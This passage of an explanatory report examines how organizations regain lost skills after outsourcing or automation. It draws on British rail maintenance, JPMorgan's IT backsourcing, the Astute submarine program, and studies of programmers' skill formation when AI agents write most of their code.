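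Network Rail became 27 percent more efficient across all its work in the five years to 2008–09, by the regulator's measure, slightly short of the 31 percent the regulator had assumed. But the regulator estimated that Network Rail's maintenance and renewal were 34 to 40 percent less efficient in 2008 than the best in Europe, the same gap as in 2003. Network Rail questioned whether the data were comparable. The estimate also includes renewal, which the company continued to contract out, so it doesn't measure in-house maintenance alone.

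### How much was due to outsourcing

Reliability began to improve before most of the workers had changed employer. In the last three months of 2003, delays attributed to Network Rail were 26 percent lower than a year earlier, although it was directly maintaining only the Reading area and, from November, Wessex. Delays in the Reading area fell by 38 percent over 24 weeks, compared with 19 to 21 percent elsewhere, but Coucher told Hope that direct employment explained only part of the difference.

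East Anglia is probably the most useful comparison. Under the New Maintenance Programme, contractors still did the repairs there, but Network Rail's engineers made the decisions, and Coucher called the performance "outstanding". This suggests that being able to decide which work to do and check it mattered more than employing the people who did it. However, East Anglia is only one area, and Coucher was a manager who helped run the scheme.

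Higher spending also explains some of the improvement. In 2003–04 spending on maintenance and renewal was 137 percent above its average in the four years before Hatfield, partly because Network Rail was working through a backlog. British Rail had estimated that it needed to replace about 800 kilometers of track a year to keep the network in steady condition. The rate of replacement had been falling for 15 years before Hatfield, starting roughly a decade before the maintenance contracts began. Traffic had also grown by 18 percent since 1997, which wore the rails out faster.

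Weak contracts made things worse. Under the original terms, a contractor increased its profit by employing fewer people, and Railtrack couldn't see what work the contractor had stopped doing. When the contracts came up for renewal in 1999 and 2000, prices jumped, and in many places Railtrack agreed to pay whatever the work cost, plus a margin. That removed the pressure to save money, and Coucher said it also gave contractors no incentive to prevent delays. Coucher still thought outsourced maintenance could work if the client specified the work precisely and made more of the decisions.

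Kemp, an engineering professor, puts more weight on how privatization divided the railway. Rolling contact fatigue depends on the steel in the rail, the shape and load of the wheels, the stiffness of the suspension and the power of the locomotive. After privatization, different companies controlled these under separate contracts, and no single organization was responsible for how they affected one another. But Kemp acknowledges that British Rail had never included this kind of fatigue in its specifications for new trains. Kemp was engineering director at the company that built the locomotive in the accident, and declares this conflict of interest. Spreading responsibility across the industry suits a train builder, but the technical argument seems sound.

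Another derailment, at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007, shows that in-house maintenance can have similar failings. Network Rail employed its own maintenance workers by then, and they had missed an inspection of a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. Investigators also found that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, maintain and inspect the bars that hold these rails in position, according to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*. The company still lacked some of the knowledge it needed to direct its workers.

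No source quantifies how much each cause contributed, but underinvestment, heavier traffic and poor coordination between track and train probably caused most of the rail cracking. Outsourcing probably did more to weaken Railtrack's response than to cause the cracks, because the company had too few people who could judge its contractors' work and could not quickly find out which track was safe. A firm that hands work to an AI agent could end up in a similar position if none of its remaining staff can judge the work, even if the agent does it well.

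### A bank that changed its mind quickly

The railway was an unusual case because it depended on physical equipment and a single national network. JPMorgan Chase also outsourced work and brought it back in-house, but this was office work. In December 2002 the bank signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its computer infrastructure, and about 4,000 employees and contractors moved to IBM. The bank canceled the deal in September 2004, soon after merging with Bank One, whose managers preferred to run their own technology. About 4,000 people began moving back in January 2005.

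As on the railway, the bank could get its capacity back because the people who did the work were still doing it. They had also been away for less than two years. Moving them out and back was still disruptive, and CIO magazine's *Backsourcing Pain* (Overby, 2005) described stalled projects and low morale.

Research on IT backsourcing relies mostly on case studies and surveys of managers, so it is better for identifying the kinds of cost involved than for estimating their size. Whitten, Chakrabarty and Wakefield (2010), in *The Strategic Choice to Continue Outsourcing, Switch Vendors, or Backsource*, count hiring and retraining, new management systems and lost performance among the costs of leaving a supplier. They found that companies tended to stay with their supplier when managers thought these costs were high. The cases of backsourcing that researchers can study were therefore probably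 easier than average, because many companies that would have found it hard to bring work back in-house never tried.

### When no contractor has the skill

Suppose the insurer in the kitchen example had outsourced its claims to another company instead of giving them to an agent. Its 40 handlers might have moved to the contractor and kept pricing water-damaged kitchens every day. If the insurer later wanted the work back, it could negotiate to take the handlers back too, and most of them would still be practiced at the job. It might have lost the ability to judge their work, as Railtrack did, but it could start to regain it by hiring a few experts and demanding better records.

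An agent leaves no such workforce to take over. The former handlers may have retired or moved into other jobs, where their skill at pricing kitchens fades. The insurer could still recruit from competitors that use human handlers, but that becomes harder as more of them switch to agents. If they all switch, the insurer's problem is closer to that of British submarine builders, who had to rebuild their skills after a long gap in orders during which no other domestic employer had used those skills.

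The insurer could have better records than Railtrack, whose records were scattered among its contractors. An agent can record every claim it handles, with the evidence and the reason for the decision. If the insurer secures these records before it loses access to the agent, new handlers can learn from them. But the insurer would have to use them to train people who had never settled a claim, whereas Network Rail, while still sorting out its own records, took over thousands of people who could already repair track.

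The insurer could avoid this by paying an outside company to keep settling a small share of its claims by hand. The contract would have to require human handlers and let the insurer check that they were doing the work. Otherwise the contractor could save money by using an AI agent too, much as the railway contractors did by cutting their crews.

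## British submarine building after a long gap in orders

When Network Rail wanted to bring its maintenance back in-house, contractors still employed thousands of people who did the work. Britain's Ministry of Defence had no such workforce when it ordered a new class of nuclear submarines in 1997. The only British yard that builds them, at Barrow-in-Furness in northwest England, lost more than three-quarters of its staff after the Cold War. The ministry had also given up much of its own engineering expertise. The first of the new submarines, HMS Astute, was almost five years late.

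The fullest account is *Learning from Experience* (2011) by RAND, an American research organization that the ministry asked to draw lessons from the program. RAND used earlier reports and interviews with program managers and shipyard staff.

### Fewer submarines, further apart

Submarine designers used to move straight from one class to the next. In an earlier study for the ministry, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), RAND found that the first boats of successive classes had been eight to ten years apart. An attack submarine took about ten years to design and build, so the projects overlapped. But the first Astute, an attack submarine, came about 16 years after the first Vanguard, a missile submarine that entered service in 1993.

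In the 1980s, the ministry began planning an ambitious attack submarine to counter the Soviet navy. When the Cold War ended, it dropped that plan and started again with a cheaper one. In RAND's view, this change delayed the new design by about a decade.

The Barrow shipyard never quite ran out of submarine work. It laid the keel of the last Vanguard-class boat in 1993, and the navy commissioned that boat in November 1999, a little over a year before the yard laid the Astute's keel. But the yard did not start another submarine for eight years, and each stage of the work went unpractised for a different length of time. Almost 20 years had passed since the Vanguard was designed. When the Astute was ready for testing, the yard had not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17.

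Barrow employed more than 13,000 people in 1990 but about 3,000 by 2005. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard kept some people busy by building naval oilers and amphibious ships. These were much simpler than submarines, and the work took designers away from the Astute submarine just when they were needed there.

### What the ministry gave up

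Before the Astute, the ministry produced the initial design of each submarine class, bought the reactor and much of the other equipment, and bore most of the risk. The ministry and the navy had hundreds of engineers and designers working on a new class. About 50 more staff at Barrow checked the yard's work and could approve small changes on the spot.

In the 1990s, the ministry came to believe a private company could do most of this more cheaply. It also thought the yard had made too much profit on the Vanguard class, although those boats had stayed within budget. So for the Astute, it gave the contractor "design authority," making it responsible for the design and for judging whether the finished boat matched it. The ministry cut its staff at Barrow to four. The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, which trained many of the ministry's submarine experts, stopped recruiting.

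The ministry transferred responsibility for the work to industry, and the planners assumed that its experts would follow. Many had already retired or changed careers, so industry lacked the people who knew how to do the work.

### The cheaper bid

Two teams competed for the contract. VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard, led one of them. Its bid allowed for higher prices from suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for years. One RAND interviewee called the proposal "an expensive and dull design." The ministry preferred a bid from GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine but promised savings from new design software and from assembling the boat in large modules.

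GEC Marconi bought the Barrow yard during the competition but kept the two bidding teams apart to preserve the contest. The yard's staff therefore saw the details of the winning bid only after the award, when they realized that GEC Marconi's team had not understood how hard the job would be.

In March 1997 the parties signed a £2.4 billion contract for the design, three boats and some years of support, when very little of the design existed. The reserve for unexpected problems had shrunk during negotiations from £451 million to £133 million, about 5 percent of the price. The norm for a complex project is 10 to 15 percent or more.

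The ministry still had enough expertise to estimate the cost, but it agreed to a price below its own estimate, so an inability to judge prices doesn't fully explain what went wrong. An election was approaching, and fear that a new government would cancel the submarines added to the pressure to sign.

### What was missing when work resumed

The design team lacked people who had designed a submarine before. GEC Marconi based the team at Farnborough and did not include the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard class. The ministry and the contractor had expected to reuse systems from older submarines and to need new designs for only four of the 13 major systems, but ten ended up new or heavily modified. The contract contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of them contradictory. The contractor had too few experienced engineers to resolve the conflicts, and the ministry was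 reluctant or unable to decide quickly, so the design fell behind.

Much of the yard's process knowledge had been in its workers' heads. Older drawings contained little detail, and craftsmen relied on years of experience to work out how to build from them. The new software produced much more detailed drawings, but the remaining workers weren't used to following them, which caused more confusion and delay. The yard also lost many skilled project managers as it changed owners three times in less than five years, ending up with BAE Systems in 1999. Construction began without proper coordination, and the yard later had to redo much of the work on the first modules.

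Most of the older equipment that the ministry had hoped to reuse was also no longer available, and finding and approving new suppliers delayed the design. RAND's two studies differ on how serious this was. The 2005 study found that suppliers had generally been available despite the gap. It reported that five non-nuclear suppliers had stopped trading, but that Barrow had replaced them or had identified alternatives. The 2011 study described the effect on suppliers as large. Both could be right, since a yard may find a new supplier for every part and still lose months doing so.

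Testing went badly as well. The navy and the ministry had overseen the testing of all earlier nuclear submarines, but this time the contractor oversaw it. Nobody began planning the tests until about five years after the contract was signed, and both sides then struggled to agree on how to show that the boat met its requirements. In September 2007, an oil pump failure damaged the bearings of two turbine generators and delayed delivery further. BAE Systems didn't involve staff at the Devonport dockyard in the tests, although they had relevant experience from refueling and repairing the navy's submarines.

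The ministry noticed the trouble late. There was no complete schedule for designing and building the submarine and no system for tracking progress, so even the contractor didn't know how far behind it was. The ministry's four people at the yard could hardly have worked it out. A firm that buys an AI agent's work could have the same problem if it keeps too few people who can recognize good progress.

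RAND doubted that better information alone would have been enough, because the ministry had also given up its authority over the design. The ministry would have needed both the right to intervene and people who knew when to use it.

### The delay and the new contract

The scale of the trouble became clear only in August 2002, when the work was more than three years late and hundreds of millions of pounds over budget. The ministry and BAE Systems renegotiated the contract in 2003. The ministry added about £430 million, and BAE Systems agreed to absorb about £250 million of the overrun. The new contract removed the overall price ceiling but limited how much BAE Systems could lose.

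The price rose by another £580 million in 2007. By 2009, the expected cost was £1.35 billion (53 percent) above the original contract price and the first boat was 57 months late, according to National Audit Office figures quoted by RAND. The navy commissioned that boat, HMS Astute, in August 2010, before the boat had finished its trials.

### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003, the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two American companies that build nuclear submarines. Electric Boat assigned about 100 experienced designers and managers to the Astute. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the others worked from the United States over a secure data link.

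They set up the design software properly and produced many of the detailed drawings. They also showed the yard how to fit out sections of the hull upright before joining them, and helped create the master schedule that the program had lacked. Eventually an Electric Boat employee ran the whole Astute project at Barrow. The design began to progress, though the ministry's closer involvement and BAE Systems' growing experience also helped.

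Electric Boat had these people partly because the United States had paid to keep its yard working. In the early 1990s, American officials considered closing the yard for some years and reopening it when they needed more submarines. RAND estimated that this would cost about £1 billion, mostly for rebuilding and retraining the workforce. It recommended that the navy order an extra submarine to fill the gap in orders, and the navy did.

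The timing was also lucky. When Barrow needed help, Electric Boat's designers had time to work on a British submarine because they were finishing the Virginia class design and the next American design was probably a decade or more away. RAND noted that two countries can't keep each other's designers employed if their programs are at the same stage. The British and American governments also had long-standing agreements on sharing nuclear technology.

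A firm that can no longer do its work without an AI agent might borrow experts from another firm that still can. It would need to find a firm with experts to spare, and a competitor may be less willing to help than an ally.

### How much was due to lost skill

RAND warned in 2005 that the effects of the gap would be hard to separate from the program's other problems. In its 2011 study, it attributed most of the lessons to the end of the Cold War and government spending cuts, which had led to the gap and the ministry's retreat. But it didn't estimate how much of the delay or extra cost came from lost skill. Much of the study's evidence came from people at the ministry and the yard, who may have found it easier to blame a gap in orders than their own decisions.

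Some of the extra cost had other causes. The £580 million increase in 2007 reflected higher inflation and assumptions about the yard's schedule that proved wrong. BAE Systems also got less surface-ship work than it had expected, so the Astute bore more of the yard's overheads. The original price was also so low that even an excellent team would probably have exceeded it.

The design software also raised costs, although the ministry had counted on it to save labor. Barrow had used similar software for its surface ships, which were far less complicated than a submarine. Electric Boat had already learned that such software needs extensive changes to suit a particular submarine and yard. Britain was short of designers who knew these tools, but this was a skill the country had never had rather than one it had lost.

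The contract also encouraged rework by paying the yard partly for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers put these in before the design was complete and later had to rip them out. RAND suggests finishing about 80 percent of the detailed computer model before construction starts, but BAE Systems began with very little of the design done because it wanted to meet the contract's dates. An experienced team might have made the same choice under the same pressure.

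Lost skill probably did much of its damage by making these other mistakes harder to notice and correct. More experienced designers might have questioned the plan to reuse so many old systems, and a full team of inspectors would probably have seen workers tearing out new pipes. The 53 percent overrun and the 57-month delay resulted from everything that went wrong, so neither figure measures the effect of the gap alone.

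### Keeping a core team or rebuilding one

Submarine design leaders are especially hard to replace. RAND estimated in 2005 that developing one takes 10 to 15 years. Engineers who leave can easily find work in other industries, and Barrow's remote location makes recruitment difficult.

RAND recommended that the ministry pay for a permanent core of about 200 designers, engineers and draftsmen, at roughly £15 million a year, or about £75,000 per person. Designing a new missile submarine would require around 750 designers at its peak, but many of the others could come from surface-ship work while the core provided the specialist knowledge.

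At that price, keeping the core for ten years would cost £150 million, so it would have paid for itself if it had prevented about a ninth of the Astute's overrun, ignoring inflation. That seems likely, but a core of designers would not have kept the yard's welders in practice or restored the ministry's inspectors. RAND's £1 billion estimate for closing and reopening Electric Boat is not directly comparable, because it covers a whole shipyard rather than just a core of designers.

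The best comparison of the two strategies comes from a US study, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007). It found that keeping surplus designers through a gap was cheaper than letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later. On the study's main assumptions, Electric Boat would complete its next design at the lowest cost if it kept at least 800 designers and engineers, including those it needed anyway for remaining work. That is much higher than Britain's 200, partly because American submarine designs typically take two to three times as much labor. The British figure is also the minimum needed to preserve the skill, whereas the American one minimizes total cost.

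Schank and colleagues also found that the navy could avoid paying for surplus staff by starting the next design early and spreading it over 20 years instead of 15. This might be even cheaper, but the design could be out of date by the time the first submarine was ready.

A core team also needs suitable work. RAND suggested improving the existing submarines, studying new designs and developing underwater drones, but doubted that this work would maintain every skill. Designers of a submarine that won't be built don't face the same discipline and never find out whether their design works. An insurer has an easier task because it can give its core team real claims every day, while a navy can't order part of a submarine to keep its team in practice.

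### Barrow since the Astute

The ministry took back much of what it had given up. By 2011, it had more than 30 people at Barrow and had reclaimed design authority from the fourth Astute onward. In 2018, it set up the Submarine Delivery Agency, which manages the purchase, support and disposal of the navy's nuclear submarines, according to the Dreadnought Alliance, a partnership working on the next missile submarines.

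The government now also plans to order submarines more steadily. In 2005, RAND recommended starting a new Astute every 18 months, or every 24 at most, to keep the yard working efficiently. If the seventh and last boat enters service in late 2026, as forecast in The Maritime Executive's *UK Pledges to Double Nuclear Attack Submarine Force* (2025), the Astutes will have entered service more than two and a half years apart on average. The government plans to build up to 12 of the next attack submarines, one every 18 months, and Barrow is doubling the size of its fabrication facility. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the yard would need significant investment in people as well as buildings.

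Barrow's workforce had recovered only slightly by 2006, to about 3,500, according to the UK government's *Supporting the Trident System*. The UK government (2026) estimates that its nuclear defense programs support 47,600 jobs nationwide, including Barrow's, and will need about 65,000 people by 2030, an increase of more than a third in about four years. If design leaders take 10 to 15 years to develop, those needed in 2030 should have started by 2020 at the latest.

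## Software teams that hand coding to agents

Unlike Barrow's submarine designers, who lost practice because the navy stopped placing orders, programmers may lose practice while their employers produce more software than ever, because AI agents now write much of it. Agents have probably taken over more of the work in software than in any other office field, so programmers are among the first workers researchers can study for the effects.

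### How much code AI writes

At Google, AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review the AI-written code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that by May 2026 AI was generating more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Rohde puts the figure at about 90 percent.

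Figures for other companies are older and mostly lower. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in some projects, and Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). In early 2026, Claude Code alone wrote about 4 percent of the changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems.

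A high AI share doesn't prove that people have stopped writing code. PulseAugur also reports that the output of Anthropic's engineers rose eightfold. If output means lines of code, and engineers used to write all of them by hand, the 20 percent not written by AI would still be 1.6 times what each engineer wrote before. That seems unlikely, and the two figures probably measure different things. A firm that wants to know whether its programmers are still in practice needs to count the code they write themselves, rather than their share of the total.

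### What people still do

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. An engineer might describe a change, reject the agent's first attempt and point out a constraint it missed, without typing any code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole.

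A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in that month or Kavukcuoglu was counting help with individual steps that did not speed up the whole process. Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

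Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind gave a rough idea of the division of labor in the talk *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026). Schillings argued that generating code has become comparatively easy for AI, but designing a system's overall structure, understanding a large codebase and planning remain hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes agents that speed up research but perform unevenly. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) writes that reviewing has become the next bottleneck.

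Programmers at companies that hand coding to agents still get plenty of practice at planning and judging code, but less at writing it and finding their own mistakes. How well they could take the work back depends partly on whether planning and judging code is enough to maintain those less-practiced skills.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

The most direct evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial run through Anthropic's fellowship program. The participants were 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that kept printing each second while other functions ran. Half could use an AI chat assistant that saw their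 code and could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining Trio's concepts.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

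Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
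| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. This doesn't prove that asking questions preserves learning, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

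The four people in the bottom row worked much as staff would at a firm that keeps AI as an adviser. They kept working on the code and asked the AI what was wrong with it, yet they were the slowest and learned the least. The seven people who asked about concepts also worked with AI advice, and they did far better. Having people take every action is evidently not enough to keep them learning if the AI does the diagnosis.

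The gap between the AI group and the group without AI was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, but the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Debugging would be one of the main skills a team needed if it went back to coding without agents.

Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants without AI did better at every level of experience, so seven years of programming didn't guarantee that someone would learn a new library while AI did the work.

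However, the trial measured a failure to learn rather than forgetting. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have lasted. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because developers who don't have to write questions think less about the problem. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

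The paper's results are much narrower than the conclusion some readers took them to prove, that AI makes people slower and dumber. Goedecke questioned that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. A developer who let AI handle Trio missed about half an hour of learning and could make it up later. The damage to a firm would come from repetition. If agents introduce a few unfamiliar libraries every month and nobody studies them, after some years the product may depend on dozens of components that no employee has understood. Amy and Mary at AccComp were in much the same position because they joined when the software already did the hard part.

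### Practising with AI and performing without it

Trials outside programming also suggest that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on whether learners do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review of the randomized evidence, describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A tutor based on GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but students who had used it later scored 17 percent lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation.

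The likely explanation is that the AI did much of the students' work in the first trial and none of it in the second. But the researchers assigned people to different tools without controlling how people used them, so the review calls this explanation plausible but not established.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a smaller-scale version of the problem AccComp's managers had. People solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 for those who had not. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask. But people were also faster with AI than they were without it afterwards, so a manager who judged them by their assisted work would have overrated their unaided skill.

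None of these experiments followed experienced programmers through months of work with agents and then tested their old skills, as NASA did with airline pilots. There is therefore much stronger evidence that programmers fail to learn skills when AI does the work for them than that they forget skills they already had.

### Developers who don't want to work unaided

When METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers, it found that they were reluctant to give it up. Its first study, from early 2025, had found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

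This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

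Pay was part of the reason, because METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50, but interviews and surveys convinced METR that the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem in an early pilot, where 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings.

Most of these developers could presumably have done the work without AI, even though they were reluctant to, and METR's timings suggest that it would not have taken them much longer. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, which means about 22 percent more time without it. For the new recruits, the difference was about 4 percent either way. Both results are compatible with no difference at all.

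METR warns that these figures are unreliable, and they probably understate how much longer work takes without AI, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. Even a few such tasks can greatly change the total. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its time on work that would take ten times as long by hand, like the task that goes from two hours to 20. If the rest of its work would take 22 percent longer, the team would need about 2.1 times as much labor without AI. The developers in the study were also using tools from late 2025, and agents have improved considerably since.

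A firm that returned to human-executed coding could also have trouble keeping its developers. If programmers turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI on projects they chose themselves, some would probably leave an employer that required it every day. Developers might more easily accept AI that only advises, but METR did not test this.

### Blocked and broken AI services

Sudden bans and outages should in principle show what people can do without AI. In the best-known ban, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

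The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing programmers there with those in other European countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which covered more than 8,000 GitHub users, they found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. More people also used tools to bypass internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from regaining access to ChatGPT. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users, and its results differed by experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

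The larger study deserves more weight, and it casts doubt on the sharp initial drop. Neither version provides much evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it. Programmers were still writing nearly all their own code and had had little time to forget how.

In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that stock trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors had come to rely on it. But investors and programmers can both wait out an outage of a few hours, and if they postpone their work, the outage doesn't show whether they could have done it without AI.

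A better test would be a team that had used agents for years and then had to work without them for several weeks. Such cases may be rare in software because teams can often switch to another supplier's agent. The Decoder reported that some Google DeepMind employees already use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models. Switching keeps the work going, but nobody finds out how much of it the team could still do without agents.

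### Fewer beginners

A firm that has lost its own programmers can try to hire others, as long as enough people are still learning the trade. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

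The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes it mainly to firms hiring fewer young people, not to their dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge that can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring.

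Firms thus seem to want more people with practical knowledge while hiring fewer of those who would acquire it next. If the 19 percent gap lasted and people left these occupations at the usual rate, the number with ten years' experience would eventually be about a fifth lower than otherwise. Experts would become scarcer and more expensive, but they would not disappear. The larger risk may be that the beginners firms do hire spend those ten years supervising agents and never practise the work themselves.

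AI may not have caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the earlier findings, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations. The second finding also means that the trend is not limited to software. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the payroll data show larger gaps than national surveys do.

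Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions studies that found negative effects on young workers in both Britain and the United States. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes research on AI and the labor market as still at a very early stage.

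AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of young Americans, but nobody can yet say how much. Higher interest rates would have given companies a reason to hire fewer beginners even without AI.

People can still become experts while using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The study found a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. This pattern was correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of the main contests, those who shifted more strongly toward the pattern tended to perform better when working without AI. The study suggests that qualifying rounds select people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it instead of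 practising.

Since both kinds of user can produce the same AI-assisted code, an employer can't tell them apart by their work. A firm that wants to keep some human capacity could include an exercise without AI in its job interviews, and perhaps repeat it every year or two for current employees.

### Why a return may be easier in software

A software team has better records than the Barrow shipyard had. The source code specifies what the program does, and a version history shows who or what changed each line. Agents can also write tests, logs and documentation as they work, often more thoroughly than people do. A good automated test could have revealed an omission like AccComp's missing depreciation entries within minutes.

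These records show what a program does much better than they show why. A line of code that delays certain payments by a day might be there to satisfy a regulator, or to work around a bug that someone has since fixed. If an agent misinterpreted the original request, the tests it wrote may also check for the wrong behavior. Developers who still have access to another AI can ask it to explain the code, but they would need some knowledge of the business to judge the explanation.

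Reviewing an agent's code should also preserve some skill. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code got the highest scores. The small gap in code reading is also encouraging. The larger gap in debugging suggests that reviewers should sometimes fix a fault themselves instead of sending it back to the agent.

This only works if people really read the code, and the volume makes that difficult. PulseAugur reports that AI migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a single day. At 1,000 lines an hour, a very fast pace, one person working full-time would need about 25 years to read it. Reviewers with a growing queue may start to approve changes at a glance, as AccComp's accountants did with their tax reports. Even conscientious people may pay less attention, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did on days without AI.

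Some programming skills may never be needed again. Most programmers stopped writing processor instructions by hand once compilers could translate more readable languages into machine code, and hardly any firm has had to go back. Agents are improving fast enough to make a similar outcome plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It has reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

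The comparison with compilers is imperfect, however, because a firm can keep a copy of its compiler and run it for decades, whereas many agents run on a supplier's computers, and the supplier can change or withdraw them. A compiler also follows fixed rules, so few people have reason to fear what it might do with access to their systems. A firm that has to give up its agents could probably manage without programmers who remember the exact syntax of a language, because AI that only advises can supply it. It would find it much harder to manage without people who can work out why a system is failing.

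The volume of work may be a bigger obstacle to resuming hand coding than lost skill. If agents have let a team of ten produce what would once have taken 80 people, the team couldn't sustain that output by hand, however good its programmers still are. It would also be responsible for all the code the agents had written. The firm would have to hire many more programmers or stop developing some of its products.

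## Klarna, Ford and other firms that cut staff for AI and then rehired

Some companies have hired people again after relying heavily on AI. The two best known are Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later, and the carmaker Ford. Both kept their AI, and both could still find practised people when they wanted them. News reports often say that the two companies replaced people with AI, regretted it and asked the same people back, but neither did quite that.

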